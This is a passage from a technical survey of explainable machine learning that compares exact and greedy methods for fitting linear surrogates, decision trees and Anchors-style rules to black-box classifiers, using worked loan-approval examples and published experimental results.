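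IHT was generally the fastest method, taking between 0.055 and 0.141 seconds on every dataset. MIP took 0.09 seconds on Credit Approval but hit the 120-second limit on the largest datasets, and MAPLE took up to 58 seconds. IHT ran on a GPU, so the comparison overstates the advantage of the algorithm itself.

Koriche and colleagues also varied the feature budget and the number of queries on four of the datasets. As the budget rose from one to eight features, the relevance errors of MIP and IHT fell steadily. LIME's error did not always fall, and on COMPAS with eight features it was about four times that of MIP. With 100 queries, MIP and IHT had lower relevance errors than LIME had with 100,000.

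The close agreement between IHT and MIP is probably due largely to the sampling. Koriche and colleagues perturb every yes-or-no feature independently, which makes the problem close to the easy case of independent features. Anchoring and random correlations in the sample complicate this only a little. A test with correlated features, such as income, savings and credit limit, would be much harder for IHT. Because each income bracket is a separate feature, independent perturbation can also place a sampled applicant in two brackets at once or in none.

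Including interactions in the surrogate would bring back correlation among the candidate features. Koriche and colleagues suggest adding products of features, such as $x_1x_2$, to the candidates and running the same algorithms. With features coded as $+1$ and $-1$, a single product can represent a function that depends only on whether two features agree, which a plain linear surrogate cannot capture at all. But 100 features have 4,950 pairwise products. If each feature keeps its original value 73% of the time, a product has a correlation of about 0.42 in absolute value with each of its factors. The convergence proof for IHT no longer applies directly, and an exact solver might be more useful here than it was in these tests.

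### Why LIME can have a lower fidelity error

LIME had a lower fidelity error than the exact solver, MIP, on most of the datasets because it solves a less restricted problem. MIP finds the minimum only among surrogates that match $f(x)$ exactly, while LIME can miss $f(x)$ if that improves the fit elsewhere.

LIME missed it in all 160 tasks. On a scale from $-1$ to $+1$, the average miss ranged from 0.026 on the easiest dataset to 0.783 on Nomao. In seven of the 80 classification tasks, the miss was larger than 1, enough to give the surrogate the wrong sign if it undershoots. LIME's advantage in fidelity rose with the size of the miss (correlation 0.92) and nearly disappeared when the miss was small. In 56 tasks, LIME had the higher fidelity error despite its extra freedom, so its choice of features was not optimal there.

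Where MIP's solution is certified optimal, LIME could only have gone below the minimum by breaking the anchoring constraint, because it kept to five features and its weights stayed within MIP's limits. For the 58 uncertified explanations, part of LIME's advantage could also come from MIP stopping too early.

It is less obvious why anchoring should improve relevance. The relevance error depends only on which inputs the surrogate cannot distinguish from $x$. Two surrogates with the same five features therefore have the same relevance error if their weights do not cancel, whether or not they match $f(x)$. So anchoring must improve relevance mainly by changing which features the method selects.

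A likely reason is that the contributions in an anchored surrogate must add up to the prediction at $x$, which favours features that support that prediction. LIME also selects features that count against the prediction if their effects are large. Suppose the model approved an applicant despite her short credit history. Refusals are more common among applicants with similarly short histories, so including this feature raises the relevance error. The applicant might still want to know that it counted against her. Relevance is a good measure of whether an explanation gives sufficient grounds for a decision, but it penalises explanations for including features that count against the decision.

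### How far exact solvers reach

Gurobi had trouble above 149 features, but exact methods can handle more. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that the formulation of Bertsimas and colleagues produced provably optimal sparse regressions with hundreds to a few thousand features. Later work replaced general-purpose solvers with specialised ones that use tighter bounds.

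Recent solvers use GPUs, which is difficult because a GPU works best when it performs the same operation on large blocks of data, and a branch-and-bound tree is irregular. Lucas and colleagues manage the tree on a CPU and use the GPU to calculate bounds for many nodes at a time. On problems with 10,000 samples and 100,000 features, their method was 35 times as fast as their CPU-only version, even before they processed nodes in parallel. It was also six times as fast as an earlier specialised solver, while commercial solvers ran out of memory. Processing nodes in parallel increased the number of nodes per second by a further factor of up to 25.

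Lucas and colleagues solve the penalty form. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, solve the budget form, and their method also covers logistic regression and related models. Earlier work, which *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (2026) extends, sped up the bound at each node but still handled one node at a time. Processing nodes in batches made Liu and Lodi's solver up to one or two orders of magnitude faster and let it close the gap on difficult problems where the one-at-a-time version could not. Their solver can also collect every support whose error is close to the minimum. An analyst could use this to check whether income and credit limit are nearly interchangeable before reporting either as the reason for a refusal.

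These results come from general regression problems, so they do not show that the same solvers would certify a surrogate for the Musk network. Besides the number of features, the difficulty depends on how the supports compare. A solver prunes quickly when the best support is clearly better than the others, but with surrogates for neural networks, many supports often have similar, mediocre errors. Unlike a statistician with a fixed dataset, the analyst can enlarge her sample by making more queries. Lucas and colleagues note that one earlier exact method reaches 10,000 to 100,000 features if the sample and the ridge penalty are large enough.

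### Whether the exact optimum is worth finding

Bertsimas and colleagues reported that exact sparse regression predicted better than the lasso while using few features. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017) expanded those simulations in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* and found that exact sparse regression often predicted new data worse than the lasso unless the signal was strong relative to the noise. Forward selection performed about as well as exact sparse regression throughout. The relaxed lasso, which mixes the lasso's shrunken weights with least-squares weights on the same features, matched the best method in every scenario.

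The exact optimum can do worse because a more thorough search is more likely to find a set of features that fits the noise by chance. The lasso's shrinkage limits this overfitting. K-LASSO refits without a penalty, which removes the shrinkage, so it corresponds to one extreme of the relaxed lasso.

The part of $f$ that a five-feature linear surrogate cannot express affects the fit much as noise would, even though labels from a deterministic model contain no noise in the usual sense. In the experiments by Koriche and colleagues, LIME's fidelity errors imply that its surrogates explained, on average, at most 57% of the variance on Credit Approval and 24% on Nomao. Fitting a surrogate to a classifier therefore often involves effective noise levels at which Hastie and colleagues would expect an exact method to perform poorly.

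Here, however, the analyst can keep querying the model. A search over $C$ supports can, by chance, understate the error by roughly $2s^2 \ln(C)/N$, where $s^2$ is the unexplained variance and $N$ is the number of queries. With $s^2 = 0.43$ and 75 million supports, this is 0.16 for 100 queries but only 0.003 for 5,000. The experiments are consistent with this estimate. With 5,000 queries, the average fidelity error on fresh inputs stayed within 0.005 of the error on the sample for the exact solver and every other method that kept to the budget.

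With very few samples, an exact method can overfit even when its labels are deterministic. In *Sparse Linear Surrogates for Interpretable Budget Allocation*, Goerigk, Hartisch and Merten (2026) built surrogates for an optimiser that divides a budget among four categories of projects. They compared an exact integer program with a heuristic that runs the lasso and then trims the weights to meet the limit. With ten training problems, the exact method showed clear signs of overfitting and usually reached its one-hour time limit. The heuristic took a fraction of a second and overfitted less, although the exact method still gave better results in most cases. The methods differ in more than search quality, because the exact program maximised the value of the final allocations while the heuristic imitated the optimal budget shares.

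For a surrogate of a black-box model, the finding of Hastie and colleagues therefore probably applies when queries are scarce and is much less relevant when they are plentiful. It also concerns only how well a surrogate predicts. In the three-feature example, $f$ has no noise and data are plentiful, yet all three fast methods select the credit limit. Using an exact search or perturbing the three features independently would change this, but adding queries would not.

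## Fitting a decision tree

A decision tree can express that a missed payment matters only for applicants with high debts, because it can test debts first and then test missed payments only on the high-debt branch. A linear surrogate can't express this because it adds up the effects of its features. Fitting a tree is difficult because the choice of the first feature affects every choice below it.

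In this section $f$ returns a decision, approve or refuse, and the features are yes-or-no. Fidelity is then the share of inputs on which the tree and $f$ agree. (If $f$ returns a score, the analyst can minimise squared error instead.)

### Greedy growth

Most software grows trees greedily from the top down. CART and C4.5, two standard methods from the 1980s and 1990s, work roughly like this:

1. Put all the sampled inputs at the root, each labelled with the output of $f$.
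2. Find the feature that best separates the approved inputs from the refused ones, and split on it.
3. Repeat step 2 in each branch, using only the inputs that reach it.
4. Stop at a depth limit, or when $f$ gives every input in the branch the same output. Label each leaf with its most common output.

Greedy methods usually choose splits by impurity, a measure of how mixed the outputs are, because a useful split often leaves the number of errors unchanged. Suppose $f$ approves 80 of the 100 inputs at a node, and a feature divides them into 40 inputs that $f$ always approves and 60 of which it approves 40. Labelling both branches "approve" still gives 20 errors, although the 40 inputs in the first branch now need no further splits. The total Gini impurity falls from 32 to 26.7, where the impurity of a node is $2p(1-p)$ times its number of inputs and $p$ is the share of them that $f$ approves.

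### Fresh samples at each node

Each split leaves fewer inputs in each branch. If the analyst starts with 5,000 queries, a branch that receives 2% of them has only 100. A share estimated from 100 queries has a standard error of up to 0.05, which is too imprecise for choosing between similar features.

To enlarge the sample in one branch, the analyst can draw more inputs, discard those that do not reach the branch, and query $f$ only on the rest. Raising that sample to 1,000 inputs takes about 45,000 draws but only 900 new queries, and cuts the standard error to 0.016.

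TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996 to explain neural networks, works on this principle. It models the distribution of the training inputs and draws new ones that satisfy the conditions on the path to a node. It also grows the tree where it expects the largest gain in fidelity, by expanding the node with the highest value of

$$\text{share of inputs that reach the node} \times (1 - \text{fidelity at the node}).$$

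If 10% of inputs reach a node and its fidelity is 0.5, the node scores 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05. TREPAN expands it before a node that 40% of inputs reach and whose fidelity is 0.9, which scores 0.4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.04. TREPAN can split on tests such as "at least two of these three conditions hold". These can make the tree smaller, but each test is harder to read.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) proposed a model extraction method that fits a mixture of normal distributions to the training inputs and samples new inputs from it within each branch of the tree. They proved that, as the number of samples grows, the tree converges to the one that greedy growth would produce with exact knowledge of $f$ and the input distribution. Drawing more samples therefore reduces sampling noise but doesn't overcome the limitations of choosing splits greedily.

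### When the greedy tree is wrong

Suppose $f$ approves an application when exactly one of two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, is present. This function is called exclusive-or (XOR), and a model that checks whether two records disagree would compute it. Each feature is present half the time, independently of the other. A third feature, $x_3$, agrees with the output of $f$ on 70% of inputs, although $f$ doesn't use it.

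With 1,000 inputs, the impurity at the root is 500. Splitting on $x_1$ or $x_2$ leaves it at 500, because $f$ approves half the inputs whether or not that feature is present. Splitting on $x_3$ lowers it to 420, so greedy growth selects $x_3$. In each resulting branch, 70% of inputs have the same output, and splitting on $x_1$ or $x_2$ leaves that proportion unchanged in both halves. The greedy tree of depth two therefore has a fidelity of 70%, while the best tree of that depth, which tests $x_1$ and then $x_2$, has a fidelity of 100%.

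Growing a deeper tree may not help. A program that stops when no split lowers the impurity stays at 70%. If it instead splits on an arbitrary one of the 40 features, it has about a 5% chance of picking $x_1$ or $x_2$ next in a given branch. More queries don't help either, since the impurities above are already exact. Perturbing each feature independently would break the link between $x_3$ and $f$, but then no feature would lower the impurity at the root, so the first split would be arbitrary.

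Queries do help if the analyst uses them to measure each feature's influence, which is the probability that changing that feature alone changes the output of $f$. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2019) studies a greedy method that splits on the feature with the greatest influence. In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have an influence of 1 and $x_3$ has 0, so the method finds the perfect tree. To estimate influence, the analyst queries $f$ on an input, changes one feature and queries it again. With 1,000 inputs and 40 features, this takes 41,000 queries at the root. Some of the changed inputs may be unrealistic.

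An alternative needs only random samples. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion*, score each feature by its correlations with $f$ both alone and in small groups. With features and outputs coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\sum_{S \ni i,\; |S| \le d} (1-\delta)^{|S|}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[f(x)\prod_{j \in S} x_j\Bigr]^2,$$

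where $S$ runs over groups of at most $d$ features that include $i$, and $\delta$ reduces the weight of larger groups. Let $\delta = 0.1$ and $d = 2$. The product $x_1x_2$ determines $f$ completely, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ each score $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The correlation of $x_3$ with $f$ is 0.4, which gives it a score of $0.9 \times 0.16 = 0.144$. The method therefore starts with $x_1$ or $x_2$. Forty features have only 780 pairs, but the number of groups grows quickly with $d$.

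### How large greedy trees can become

Splitting on influence avoids the XOR failure, but the resulting tree can still be much larger than necessary. Blanc and colleagues assume that inputs are uniformly distributed and that some tree with $s$ leaves reproduces $f$ exactly. They prove that a tree grown by influence needs at most

$$s^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon)\,\log(1/\varepsilon))}$$

leaves to disagree with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this is roughly $s^{\log s}$, and they construct functions for which the greedy tree really does grow at about that rate. If we ignore the constants, a function that needs 16 leaves could lead to a greedy tree with $16^4$, or 65,536. Perfect fidelity can be even more expensive. For some functions, the smallest exact tree has $s$ leaves and the greedy one has exponentially many in $s$.

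Methods that split on impurity can have no similar guarantee, because on XOR they may need a number of leaves exponential in the number of features before they do better than guessing. If $f$ is monotone, meaning that switching a feature on never turns an approval into a refusal, influence amounts to correlation and the bound drops to $s^{O(\sqrt{\log s}/\varepsilon)}$. Even then, every impurity-based method sometimes needs a tree larger than any fixed power of $s$.

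A black-box model is unlikely to exactly match a small tree, but a small tree may still approximate it. *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* (2020) describes monotone functions that some tree with $s$ leaves matches on 99% of inputs, yet any standard top-down method needs about $s^{\log s}$ leaves to reach even 51% agreement with them. These functions are worst cases, but they show that low fidelity from such a method is not evidence that every small tree would have low fidelity.

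### Exact search

An exact search compares whole trees instead of committing to one split at a time. The usual objective is the share of sampled inputs on which the tree and $f$ disagree, plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf. Let $V(D, d)$ be the lowest cost of handling a set of inputs $D$ with a subtree of depth at most $d$. Then

$$V(D,d) = \min\Bigl\{\lambda + e(D),\;\; \min_j \bigl[V(D_{j=1},\, d-1) + V(D_{j=0},\, d-1)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

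The first option is to stop and make $D$ a leaf. Its error $e(D)$ is the number of inputs in $D$ with the less common output, divided by the size of the whole sample. The second option is to split on the best feature $j$ and solve both branches optimally. At depth zero, only the first option is available.

Solvers compute this with dynamic programming, which reduces the depth-four search over 20 features to 87,441 subproblems. But a depth-five search over 100 features still has about 2.5 billion subproblems, so solvers also need to discard most of them without solving them.

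They do this with bounds like those in branch and bound for linear surrogates. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, describe a simple one, which is enough to solve the XOR example with $\lambda = 0.01$:

1. The solver tries $x_1$ at the root and $x_2$ below it. The tree has four leaves and no errors, so it costs 0.04.
2. It considers $x_3$ at the root. Each branch has 500 of the 1,000 inputs, and 150 of them have the less common output. Making the branch a leaf would cost 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16.
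3. Splitting the branch would create at least two leaves, which cost at least 0.02 even if they make no errors. Each branch therefore costs at least 0.02 in any case.
4. Every tree with $x_3$ at the root costs at least 0.04, so none can beat the tree from step 1. The solver discards all of them without examining a single split below $x_3$.

The same argument rules out every irrelevant feature at the root.

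Another bound uses the similarity between subproblems. Suppose that "debts above 50% of income" and "debts above 51% of income" select sets that differ by 12 of the 1,000 inputs. If the best subtree for the first set has a loss of 0.090, the best subtree of the same depth for the second has a loss of at least 0.078, because dropping 12 inputs can remove at most 12 errors, or 0.012 of the loss. This bound is useful for numerical features, where many thresholds select nearly the same inputs.

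Methods like these made exact trees practical. In 2017, Bertsimas and Dunn formulated tree fitting as a mixed-integer program, but their method did not converge on larger problems. In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019), Hu, Rudin and Seltzer presented what they called the first practical algorithm for optimal trees on yes-or-no features. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, later solvers added better caching and bounds, and a 2025 method handles numerical features with many possible thresholds.

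van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, a study they revised in 2026, report approximate running times for the exact solver STreeD on synthetic data. For trees of depth four, the times were:

| Yes-or-no features | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | Seconds | Seconds | Minutes |
| 100 | Seconds | Seconds | Minutes |
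| 200 | Seconds | Minutes | Over two hours |
| 300 | Minutes | Over two hours | Over two hours |

A surrogate for the forty-feature loan model is well within this range if the features are yes-or-no and the tree is shallow enough to read. Numerical features make the problem harder, because income alone could yield thousands of yes-or-no questions.

### Guesses from a reference ensemble

In 2022, McTavish and colleagues proposed using a fast, accurate ensemble of trees to guide the exact search. One use is to choose thresholds for numerical features. The analyst trains a boosted ensemble of one-question trees, collects its thresholds, and removes the least important ones until removing more would reduce accuracy. The exact solver then considers only the remaining thresholds.

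Babbar and colleagues tested this on 2,000 examples from each of four datasets. Including every possible threshold produced about 3,000 to 5,000 yes-or-no features per dataset, while the guesses reduced them to between 40 and 60. The training objective hardly changed, and the solvers ran orders of magnitude faster. (They used their own near-exact solvers for this test, but report that McTavish and colleagues found the same with an exact one.)

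The ensemble can also supply guessed lower bounds. The solver assumes that no small subtree will make fewer errors on a set of inputs than the ensemble does. If the ensemble makes errors on 30 of the 1,000 inputs within some branch, the guessed bound for that branch is 0.03 plus the penalty for one leaf, or 0.04 with $\lambda = 0.01$. That is twice the simple bound of 0.02, so the solver can discard more trees. But if a small subtree would make fewer errors than the ensemble, the solver may discard the best tree, and its result is no longer certified as optimal.

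To guess these bounds for a surrogate, the analyst has to train a separate ensemble to imitate the black-box model $f$. Using $f$ itself would not help, because it makes no errors on its own outputs, so the guess would never exceed the penalty for one leaf.

### Limited lookahead

Greedy choices do the most damage near the root, where they affect the most inputs. Babbar and colleagues examined large collections of near-optimal trees and found that splits closer to the leaves were generally more likely to be the ones a greedy method would choose. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore searches exactly only where it matters most:

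1. Consider every combination of splits down to a chosen lookahead depth.
2. Complete each candidate greedily below that depth, and use the cost of the completed tree to compare candidates.
3. Keep the top of the best tree, and replace the greedy subtrees below it with optimal ones.

A lookahead of one level solves the XOR example. When SPLIT tries $x_1$ at the root, greedy growth splits on $x_2$ next and the completed tree has no errors, whereas trying $x_3$ at the root gives a tree with 30% error.

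A lookahead of one level isn't enough if $f$ depends on whether an odd number of three features are present and a decoy again agrees with $f$ on 70% of inputs. After a split on any of the three features, an XOR problem in the other two remains, and the greedy method splits on the decoy instead. SPLIT therefore puts the decoy at the root, and with a depth limit of three, even optimal subtrees below it can't make the tree match $f$ exactly. A lookahead of two levels finds a tree that does.

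In their experiments, Babbar and colleagues limited trees to depth five and mostly used a lookahead of two. On a bike-rental dataset with 99 yes-or-no features, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, while the exact solver GOSDT took about 1,000. LicketySPLIT, a variant that looks ahead one level at a time all the way down the tree, usually took about one second. Its running time is polynomial and grows with the square of both the number of features and the depth.

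With a penalty of 0.001 per leaf, SPLIT's objective was within roughly 0.001 of the optimum, equivalent to one additional error per 1,000 inputs. When the penalty was so high that the best tree had very few leaves, SPLIT was sometimes slower than GOSDT, but both took only about a second.

There are often many near-optimal trees. On a home-loan dataset, a version of SPLIT that collects them found 542 trees, of which 528 had an objective within 0.01 of the optimum. As with near-optimal linear surrogates, the analyst can check whether these trees all lead to the same explanation.

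### How much exact trees improve on greedy ones

Published comparisons of greedy and exact trees have reached different conclusions. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute this mainly to depth limits, because some studies limited both kinds of tree to the same depth and others let the greedy tree grow freely. They compared the two on 109 public datasets, each with two classes, between 250 and 100,000 examples and at most 50 original features. They gave CART and the exact method the same yes-or-no features and used cross-validation to choose each tree's size.

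With the same depth limit, the exact trees were more accurate than CART's on new data, on average by 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Without a depth limit, CART was marginally more accurate than the exact trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. Exact search is therefore mainly useful for trees that have to be small, such as surrogates.

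The comparison also showed that greedy trees were significantly more accurate when they used impurity or a similar measure than when they counted errors, but the reverse was true of exact trees. Exact methods should therefore minimise errors directly, which for a surrogate means optimising fidelity itself.

The labels in all 109 datasets come from real data rather than a model, so these results measure prediction, not fidelity. Van der Linden and colleagues' synthetic experiments are closer to surrogate fitting because the labels come from a known rule and the analyst can generate as many as she likes.

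In one of these, a random tree of depth three labelled the inputs. With more than 1,000 examples, the exact method and unrestricted CART both reached 100% accuracy, but CART used 11 leaves on average where eight were enough. CART with a depth limit of three stopped improving at about 98%, because its greedy choices no longer changed as data was added. One would expect this from the convergence proof for model extraction.

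When the labels came from a linear rule, no small tree could reproduce them exactly, as is usually the case with a black-box model. Exact trees were again more accurate than CART trees of the same depth. CART without a depth limit was more accurate than either but produced much larger trees.

As with linear surrogates, overfitting should matter little when queries are plentiful. On real datasets, exact trees overfitted more than greedy ones when examples were scarce and the tree size was not tuned. Tuning removed this disadvantage, and more data made tuning less important.

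Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025) state in *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* that exact algorithms make trees more useful as global surrogates, but do not measure the improvement. The results on real and synthetic labels suggest a modest average gain in fidelity at a fixed size. The gain could be much larger for a model with strong interactions, like the XOR example.

### Born-again trees

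When $f$ is an ensemble of trees, the analyst may want a born-again tree, which gives the same output as $f$ on every input. Its fidelity is perfect by definition, so the only thing left to optimize is its size.

Vidal and Schiffer proved in 2020 that finding the smallest born-again tree is NP-hard. This can be shown by a reduction from SAT. Suppose a logical formula has $m$ clauses, such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", each with three different variables. The corresponding ensemble has one small tree per clause, which votes 1 if the clause is true, and $m-1$ trees that always vote 0. A majority of the $2m-1$ trees votes 1 exactly when all $m$ clauses are true. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the ensemble always returns 0 and its smallest born-again tree is a single leaf. Otherwise the tree needs at least one split. Even checking whether one leaf is enough is therefore as hard as SAT.

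Their exact algorithm reads the thresholds from inside the ensemble, so it needs more than query access. The thresholds cut the input space into cells, and the ensemble's output is constant within each cell. The algorithm then applies dynamic programming to boxes made of adjacent cells:

1. If every cell in a box has the same output, the box needs only a leaf.
2. Otherwise, try each threshold that cuts the box in two, and look up the smallest tree for each part.
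3. Keep the cut that gives the smallest result. For depth, this is one plus the deeper of the two subtrees; for size, it is the total number of leaves.

The number of boxes grows very quickly. Ten features with three thresholds each give about a million cells and ten billion boxes. Bounds reduce the search, since a box never needs a deeper tree than a larger box containing it, but the method is practical only for fairly small ensembles.

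Even the smallest born-again tree may be too large to read. Suppose an ensemble has 21 trees that each test a different yes-or-no feature, and it approves an applicant if at least 11 of them vote to approve. The ensemble has only 42 leaves. A leaf of the born-again tree can output "approve" only if the path to it has established 11 approving votes, because otherwise the remaining votes could reverse the decision. If two applicants each have exactly 11 approving votes, but from different sets of trees, they can't reach the same leaf, because they don't share 11 approving votes. There are 352,716 such sets, and the same argument applies to refusals, so the born-again tree needs at least 705,432 leaves.

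A tree that only approximates the ensemble can be much smaller than one that matches it exactly. With nine voting trees instead of 21, the smallest exact tree has 252 leaves. A tree that tests only five of the features needs 20 leaves, and it agrees with the ensemble on 78.5% of inputs if each feature is present half the time, independently of the others.

A born-again tree can be larger because some of its branches handle inputs that never occur. Vidal and Schiffer therefore also tested a pruning step that removes branches no training example reaches. The pruned tree still matches the ensemble on the training data but may differ elsewhere.

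Other methods fit a small tree to the ensemble from the start. *Collective LIME* (Romero Morales, 2025) shows an optimal surrogate tree from Piccialli and colleagues (2024) that has only two questions and three leaves. Such a tree is easy to read, but unlike a born-again tree, it needs to be reported with an estimate of its fidelity to the ensemble.

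## Fitting rules and choosing a set of explanations

Each path through a decision tree is a rule, such as "if the applicant missed a payment and has high debts, refuse". An analyst who has to explain only one decision can search for such a rule without fitting the rest of the tree.

### One rule for one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, search for a short list of conditions that is enough to fix the model's output. Every condition in the rule must hold for $x$, the input whose prediction needs explaining. Two numbers describe a rule $A$:

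$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[f(z) = f(x) \;\big|\; z \text{ meets } A\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[z \text{ meets } A\bigr].$$

A rule's precision is the share of the perturbed inputs satisfying it that get the decision being explained, and its coverage is the share of all perturbed inputs that satisfy it. Suppose 12% of the perturbed applications show a steady income and no missed payment, and $f$ approves 97% of those. As an explanation of an approval, the rule "steady income and no missed payment" then has a coverage of 0.12 and a precision of 0.97. Precision is one minus the relevance error from the earlier sections, applied to a rule instead of a weighted sum.

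An anchor is a rule whose precision is at least $\tau$, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. The goal is to find the anchor with the highest coverage. Nobody can compute a rule's precision exactly for a black-box model, so they require only that it reaches $\tau$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

With forty features, $x$ meets about $10^{12}$ different rules, because each of its forty values can be in the rule or out of it. Anchors therefore uses beam search, which builds rules one condition at a time and keeps several candidates alive:

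1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Extend each current rule by one more condition that $x$ meets.
3. Estimate the precision of the extended rules and keep the best ten.
4. If any of these is an anchor, remember the one with the highest coverage.
5. Return to step 2. Discard any rule whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor so far, since further conditions can only lower it. Stop when no candidates remain.

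For tabular data, the method samples inputs that meet a rule by holding the rule's features fixed and copying the others from a real record. This keeps the copied features consistent with one another, though they may clash with the fixed ones. For text, it replaces the words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech.

### Which rule gets the next query

The first round has forty candidate rules. Testing each with 1,000 queries would take 40,000 queries, most of them on obviously poor rules. Ribeiro and colleagues treat allocating queries as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each rule is a machine, and each pull is a query on an input that meets the rule. The reward is 1 if $f$ gives the same output for that input as for $x$.

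Their algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps a confidence interval for the precision of each rule. Suppose the intervals are currently as follows.

| Rule | Estimated precision | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady income | 0.90 | 0.78 to 0.97 |
| Low debts | 0.84 | 0.70 to 0.93 |
| Long residence | 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.70 |

"Steady income" leads, and "low debts" is the rival with the highest upper limit. The algorithm makes one query for each of these two rules and none for "long residence", then updates the two intervals and compares the candidates again. Sampling stops when the rival's upper limit is at most $\varepsilon$ above the leader's lower limit, where the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 in the experiments. The gap here is 0.93 − 0.78 = 0.15, so sampling continues. When it stops, the leader's true precision is within 0.1 of the best candidate's, with probability at least 95%. The beam version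 applies the same idea to the best ten rules.

To decide whether a rule is an anchor, the method keeps sampling until the rule's interval lies entirely above or entirely below $\tau$. This can take many queries when the rule's precision is close to $\tau$. Confirming by two standard errors that a precision of 0.951 exceeds 0.95 would take roughly 190,000, so in practice the analyst needs to cap the number of queries. Ribeiro and colleagues report that their explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by storing rules from earlier explanations and adapting them to new inputs.

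### Precise rules can be long

The statistical guarantee covers a rule's precision under the sampling distribution, but not its length. A rule that lists every feature of $x$ is always precise enough, so the search always finds some anchor, but that anchor may apply to almost no other inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from a census dataset in which the model assigned a man a 57% probability of earning over \$50,000. His anchor has nine conditions, including his country, race, age bracket and occupation. A reader can learn little from it except that the prediction is close to the decision boundary.

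The beam can also miss a short rule. Suppose there are forty features, each present half the time independently of the others, and $f$ approves when exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is present. The applicant has $x_1$ but not $x_2$. The rule "$x_1$ present, $x_2$ absent" has perfect precision and covers a quarter of all inputs. But in the first round, all forty single conditions have a precision of 50%, so the ten survivors are essentially random. There is a 56% chance that neither of the two useful conditions is among them.

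No efficient method can guarantee short rules in general. Koriche and colleagues cite proofs that, for neural networks and even for decision trees, it is NP-hard to find a sufficiently precise rule whose length is within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the shortest such rule, where $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ is any positive constant. A rule that lists all $d$ features is at most $d$ times as long as the shortest one, so an efficient method can guarantee hardly any improvement over listing every feature.

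Blanc, Lange and Tan published a more encouraging result in 2021. If a shallow tree agrees closely with $f$, the path that a random input $x$ follows through the tree is probably a precise rule. For example, if the tree disagrees with $f$ on 1% of inputs, at most 10% of inputs can land in leaves where the disagreement exceeds 10%. The guarantee is for typical inputs, so an unusual applicant may be among the exceptions.

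*ReasonX* (2026) reads rules off a surrogate tree in this way. On 100 test inputs, its rules had higher average precision and coverage than those of Anchors, but were longer on average. It was also 10 to 100 times faster, because Anchors has to query $f$ repeatedly for every explanation.

The linear explanations of Koriche and colleagues can also give a rule with a stated bound on its precision. If the weights of a five-feature explanation do not cancel, the explanation can be used as a five-condition rule, with a precision of at least one minus the bound on the relevance error. At $\sigma = 1$, a fidelity error of 0.02 guarantees a precision of about 90%.

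### What anchors did for users

Ribeiro and colleagues first simulated users on three tabular datasets with three models each. Anchors applied to only 1% to 29% of new inputs on average, but were right on 93% to almost 100% of those. A simulated user who applied LIME's linear explanations to every input was right 66% to 81% of the time. When the simulation ignored LIME's less confident predictions, with a cutoff tuned on the test set to match the anchors' precision, neither method consistently applied to more inputs.

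They then ran a study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students predicted what a model would do on new inputs and could answer "I don't know". The models predicted income, predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, and answered questions about two pictures. The table shows the results in percent, before the students saw any explanation and after they saw one.

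| Task | Correct when they answered: none | LIME | Anchor | Share answered: none | LIME | Anchor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 54.8 | 68.3 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 89.2 | 43.1 |
| Rearrest | 83.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 63.5 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| Picture 1 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 93.0 | 39.8 | 71.5 | 31.9 |
| Picture 2 | 68.4 | 76.3 | 98.9 | 30.8 | 54.2 | 27.3 |

With anchors, the students mostly learned when to abstain. On the income task, students who saw one LIME explanation got roughly 61% of all cases right and 28% wrong, while those who saw one anchor got 43% right and none wrong. Which is better depends on how harmful a confident mistake is. LIME was better on the rearrest task, where students were as precise with it as with anchors and answered twice as often. After a second explanation on the income task, precision with anchors fell to 87.4%, slightly below LIME's 89.9%. After one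 explanation, students took between a third and two thirds as long to answer with anchors as with LIME.

Two anchors for different inputs can also contradict each other, so an applicant covered by both could receive two incompatible reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely in practice, but *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their setup on the same three datasets with four kinds of model and found conflicting anchors in every case, often most for logistic regression and fewest for random forests. High precision limits how many inputs a conflict can affect. Wherever two anchors disagree, at least one is wrong, so if both have 95% precision under the same distribution and equal coverage, they can overlap on at most 10% of the inputs each covers.

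### Rule sets for the whole model

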